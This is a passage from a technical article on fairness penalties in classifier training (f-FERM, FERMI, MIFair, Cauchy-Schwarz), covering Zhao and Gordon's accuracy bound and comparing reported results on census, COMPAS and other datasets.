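f-FERM applies the same idea to any f-divergence, a measure of the form Σ Q f(P/Q) with a convex function f. In this case, P is the joint distribution of decision and group, and Q is the product of their marginals. Baharlouei and colleagues use the convex conjugate of f,

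f\*(v) = max over t of [ vt − f(t) ]

A convex function is the highest of the straight lines that lie on or below it, so f(t) is in turn the maximum of vt − f\*(v) over v. Putting the ratio P/Q in place of t and multiplying by Q removes the division:

D_f = max over V of Σ over ŷ, a of [ v(ŷ,a) P(ŷ,a) − f\*(v(ŷ,a)) P(ŷ) p_a ]

For a fixed V, this is again an average over records. For mutual information, f(t) = t ln t and f\*(v) = e^(v−1), and the best entry is 1 + ln[P(ŷ,a)/(P(ŷ)p_a)]. For chi-squared dependence, f(t) = (t − 1)² and f\*(v) = v + v²/4.

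The general convergence guarantee is weaker than FERMI's, at order 1/ε⁸ steps. For chi-squared dependence, the guarantee improves to FERMI's order of 1/ε⁵ because the expression is then strongly concave in V.

Baharlouei and colleagues also consider populations that change after training. They first require the divergence to be at most κ for every distribution close to the training data. Because non-convex constraints are hard to handle in training, they then replace this constraint with a penalty, so the method no longer enforces the limit κ.

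### The cost in errors

Reducing the demographic parity gap limits how accurate a model can be when the groups' true labels differ. For group a, let b_a be the share of people with a positive label and e_a the model's error rate. Zhao and Gordon prove that

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − Δ_DP

Within a group, the approval rate q_a can differ from the share of positive labels b_a only if the model makes mistakes, so |b_a − q_a| ≤ e_a. By the triangle inequality, |b₀ − b₁| is at most |b₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − b₁|, which is at most e₀ + Δ_DP + e₁.

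In the census records, the two groups' shares with high incomes differ by 19.7 points. If the gap is at most 5 points, their error rates must add up to at least 14.7 points. The bound doesn't weight groups by size, so the overall error can be low even when the error in a small group is high. In the earlier example of a lender with groups of 80% and 20%, the most accurate way to reach parity has an overall error of 4%, but all the errors fall on the smaller group, whose error rate is 20%.

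Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the census records with a neural network and an adversary trained to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer. The table gives their results in percentage points, with the bound applied to each measured gap in the last column.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Demographic parity gap | Smallest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
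| none | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

A weight of 0.1 had no useful effect. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points but added 6.5 points to the sum of the errors. The bound doesn't explain this increase, because the network's errors were well above the minimum at every weight. Even exact parity requires a sum of only 19.7 points, less than the unpenalised network's 27.5, so the bound alone would allow parity without any loss of accuracy.

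They also prove that similar representations lead to similar error rates in the two groups, provided the labels contain little noise and the best decision rules for the groups are close. In the experiment, the difference in error rates hardly changed, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 10.6 at weights of 1 and 5 and 11.2 at a weight of 50.

No comparable cost applies in general to equal opportunity or equalised odds, since a perfect predictor satisfies both.

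### A yardstick for penalties

A penalty should at least do better than randomly replacing the model's decisions with the majority label. Lowy and colleagues include this as a "naïve baseline", replacing each decision with probability p. This multiplies every gap by exactly 1 − p, so the method can reach any target without a dependence measure, but it quickly loses accuracy.

Random replacement would narrow the gap for Zhao and Gordon's unpenalised network from 18.9 to 3.2 points, with an error of about 23%. Training with the adversary produced the same gap with an error of 16.6%.

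The experiments below all come from papers that propose one of the methods being compared. In their main results, none of these papers calculates the upper bound on the group-fairness gap implied by the penalty value reached in training.

### Penalty values and measured gaps

Monnier and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the census records, with eight groups defined by sex, race and whether a person lives in a family, and averaged the results over five runs. As they increased the weight η on their mutual-information penalty, both the penalty and the gaps between pairs of groups fell sharply. Every gap was within 20 points on demographic parity once η reached about 0.16, but equal opportunity required an η of about 13, roughly 80 times as large. A weight that works for one criterion therefore may not work for another.

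A limit of 20 percentage points is also generous for these data. About a quarter of people earn a high income, and group rates of 25% and 5% would meet the limit even though one is five times the other.

The penalty values are hard to use for a bound. Monnier and colleagues report a mutual information of 0.0037 for demographic parity in a model trained without a penalty. That would limit the gap between men and women to about 9 points, half of what Zhao and Gordon measured for an unpenalised network. In a separate comparison with 20 groups, Monnier and colleagues' unpenalised model has a value of 0.028. The two mutual information values may be on different scales, which a reader would notice only by calculating the bound.

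The comparison with 20 groups is between MIFair and a method that uses kernel density estimates to penalise the sum of the groups' distances from the overall rate. In the table, strength is the weight as a fraction of its maximum. The last column is the accuracy that random replacement would have at the same sum, assuming that 75% of people have low incomes.

| Penalty and strength | Mutual information (nats) | Sum of distances | Accuracy | Random replacement |
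|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.028 | 1.10 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| MIFair, 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.61 | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| MIFair, 0.75 | 0.012 | 0.54 | 82.7% | 79.9% |
| MIFair, 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.19 | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| Kernel density, 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.086 | 67.6% | 76.1% |
| Kernel density, 0.9 | 0.0054 | 0.081 | 60.2% | 76.1% |

Lower mutual information did not always mean smaller gaps. At half strength, MIFair almost halved the sum while the mutual information stayed the same. At the highest strength shown, MIFair had slightly lower mutual information than the kernel method but a sum more than twice as large. The table omits the kernel method at half strength because the paper reports a sum of 0.021 and a mutual information of 0.32 nats, and the same yes-or-no decisions cannot produce both.

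The kernel method's smaller sums are a weak result here, because in both rows it was less accurate than a model that predicts a low income for everyone, which has no gap. MIFair beat random replacement at every strength, but by less than two points at the highest strength.

Monnier and colleagues also predicted hair colour from celebrity photographs, with three classes and four groups defined by sex and whether the person was labelled "chubby". The strongest penalty reduced the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by at most 9.1%. The reduction in mutual information lowers the upper bound on the gap by 80%.

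### Conditional penalties on five datasets

Xu's experiments compare a conditional mutual-information penalty with up to six other fairness methods on bank marketing, celebrity photograph, census income, COMPAS and occupation data. The neural methods all use the same type of network and five-fold cross-validation.

The amount of useful information the model lost by reducing dependence varied between datasets. On the bank records, the model lost little until its conditional mutual information was close to zero, and then the loss rose steeply. On the census and COMPAS records, the loss was more gradual. A developer therefore can't expect a weight or target that worked on one dataset to cause a similar loss on another.

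On the four datasets with yes-or-no labels, Xu also measured the equalised odds gap. Lower values of the penalty generally went with smaller gaps for Xu's own method, but the pattern was weaker across methods. FairDRO had a small advantage for random decisions on the census records, but not when compared on accuracy and the equalised odds gap. One likely reason is that these two were measured on thresholded decisions.

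For the occupation data, Xu reports accuracy against conditional mutual information but not the largest gap between racial groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smallest groups benefited. A useful bound would be unattainable here anyway. Even if the records were spread evenly over the 180 combinations of label and group, the conditional mutual information would have to be about 0.000014 nats to guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points in the rate of any one prediction among people with the same occupation. That is far below the sampling bias of roughly 0.6 nats estimated earlier for the main version.

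### Different measures, different gaps

Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty with mutual information, HSIC, MMD and a direct penalty on the difference in average predictions. They trained each method on ten splits of the data. The table gives the averages for two of their settings, with gaps in percentage points.

| Penalty | Census, sex: accuracy | Census, sex: parity gap | Census, sex: equal opportunity gap | COMPAS, race: parity gap | COMPAS, race: equal opportunity gap |
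|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Difference in averages | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

On the census records, the mutual-information penalty gave the smallest parity gap between men and women but widened the equal opportunity gap from 8.4 to 12.5 points. Three other penalties roughly doubled that gap. This is consistent with the two gaps needing separate bounds. Monnier and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they penalised differences in accuracy between groups. Those differences disappeared, but the parity gaps narrowed only slightly and some equal opportunity gaps grew.

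The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. Models trained with it had the smallest equal opportunity gap for both sex and race on the census records, COMPAS and a newer income dataset, while models trained with a mutual information penalty had the smallest parity gap in four of those six comparisons. Small parity and equal opportunity gaps don't imply a small equalised odds gap. Because men and women in the census records have high incomes at very different rates, an informative model can have equal approval rates and equal true-positive rates only if its false-positive rates differ.

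Each row is one tuned setting, and the table doesn't give the attained penalty values, so a measure could do better simply because tuning found a better weight for it.

On the census records, raising the Cauchy-Schwarz weight from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it to 0.1 made fairness markedly worse. If training had reached a global minimum at each weight, the higher weight could not have increased the penalty on the training data. The reversal must therefore come from incomplete optimisation, differences between the training and test data, or the difference between the penalised scores and the thresholded decisions.

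### Small batches and many attributes

FERMI's 2021 tests are older but examine batch size and the number of groups more thoroughly. Lowy and colleagues compared batches of 1 to 64 records, using logistic regression on the census records. FERMI had the best trade-off at every size, and with batches of four it almost matched its results on the full data. With batches of one, none of the three competing penalties beat random replacement.

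In the later f-FERM experiments, the choice of divergence also mattered more with small batches. Baharlouei and colleagues trained on census records with four groups defined by sex and race, and measured the largest gap between any two. Results differed noticeably between divergences with batches of eight, but not significantly with larger batches. Mutual information did best when the penalty was weak, raising accuracy and narrowing the gap, but no divergence was best in every experiment. The researchers recommend choosing one by cross-validation, as for any other training setting.

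FERMI also worked well with missing data. Lowy and colleagues hid the sex of 90% of the people in the census records, which left about 3,000 records for calculating the penalty. FERMI's trade-off became only slightly worse, while the other methods were barely better than random replacement. However, the entries were hidden at random. If people in one group were less likely to disclose their membership, the remaining records could give a misleading estimate of the dependence.

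In one test, a neural network classified online comments as toxic or not. Without a penalty, it wrongly flagged comments in the Muslim and Jewish group more often than those in the Christian group. FERMI and a kernel-based method called MinDiff performed similarly with batches of 128, but FERMI had the better trade-off with batches of 16.

In the most demanding test, Lowy and colleagues used the communities and crime data, with three outcome classes and 1 to 18 yes-or-no protected attributes. At a fixed level of measured violation, test error rose with the number of attributes. FERMI had the lowest error, and its advantage was greatest with many attributes and strict limits on violation, such as 0.02.

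With all 18 attributes there are 262,144 possible groups, but the dataset has only about 2,000 communities, so more than 99% of the groups are empty. A small violation on these data therefore gives no information about most of the possible groups, and the convergence theorem covers only those that occur. Lowy and colleagues report the measured violations but not the attained values of χ², so one can't tell from their results how close the gaps came to the bound.
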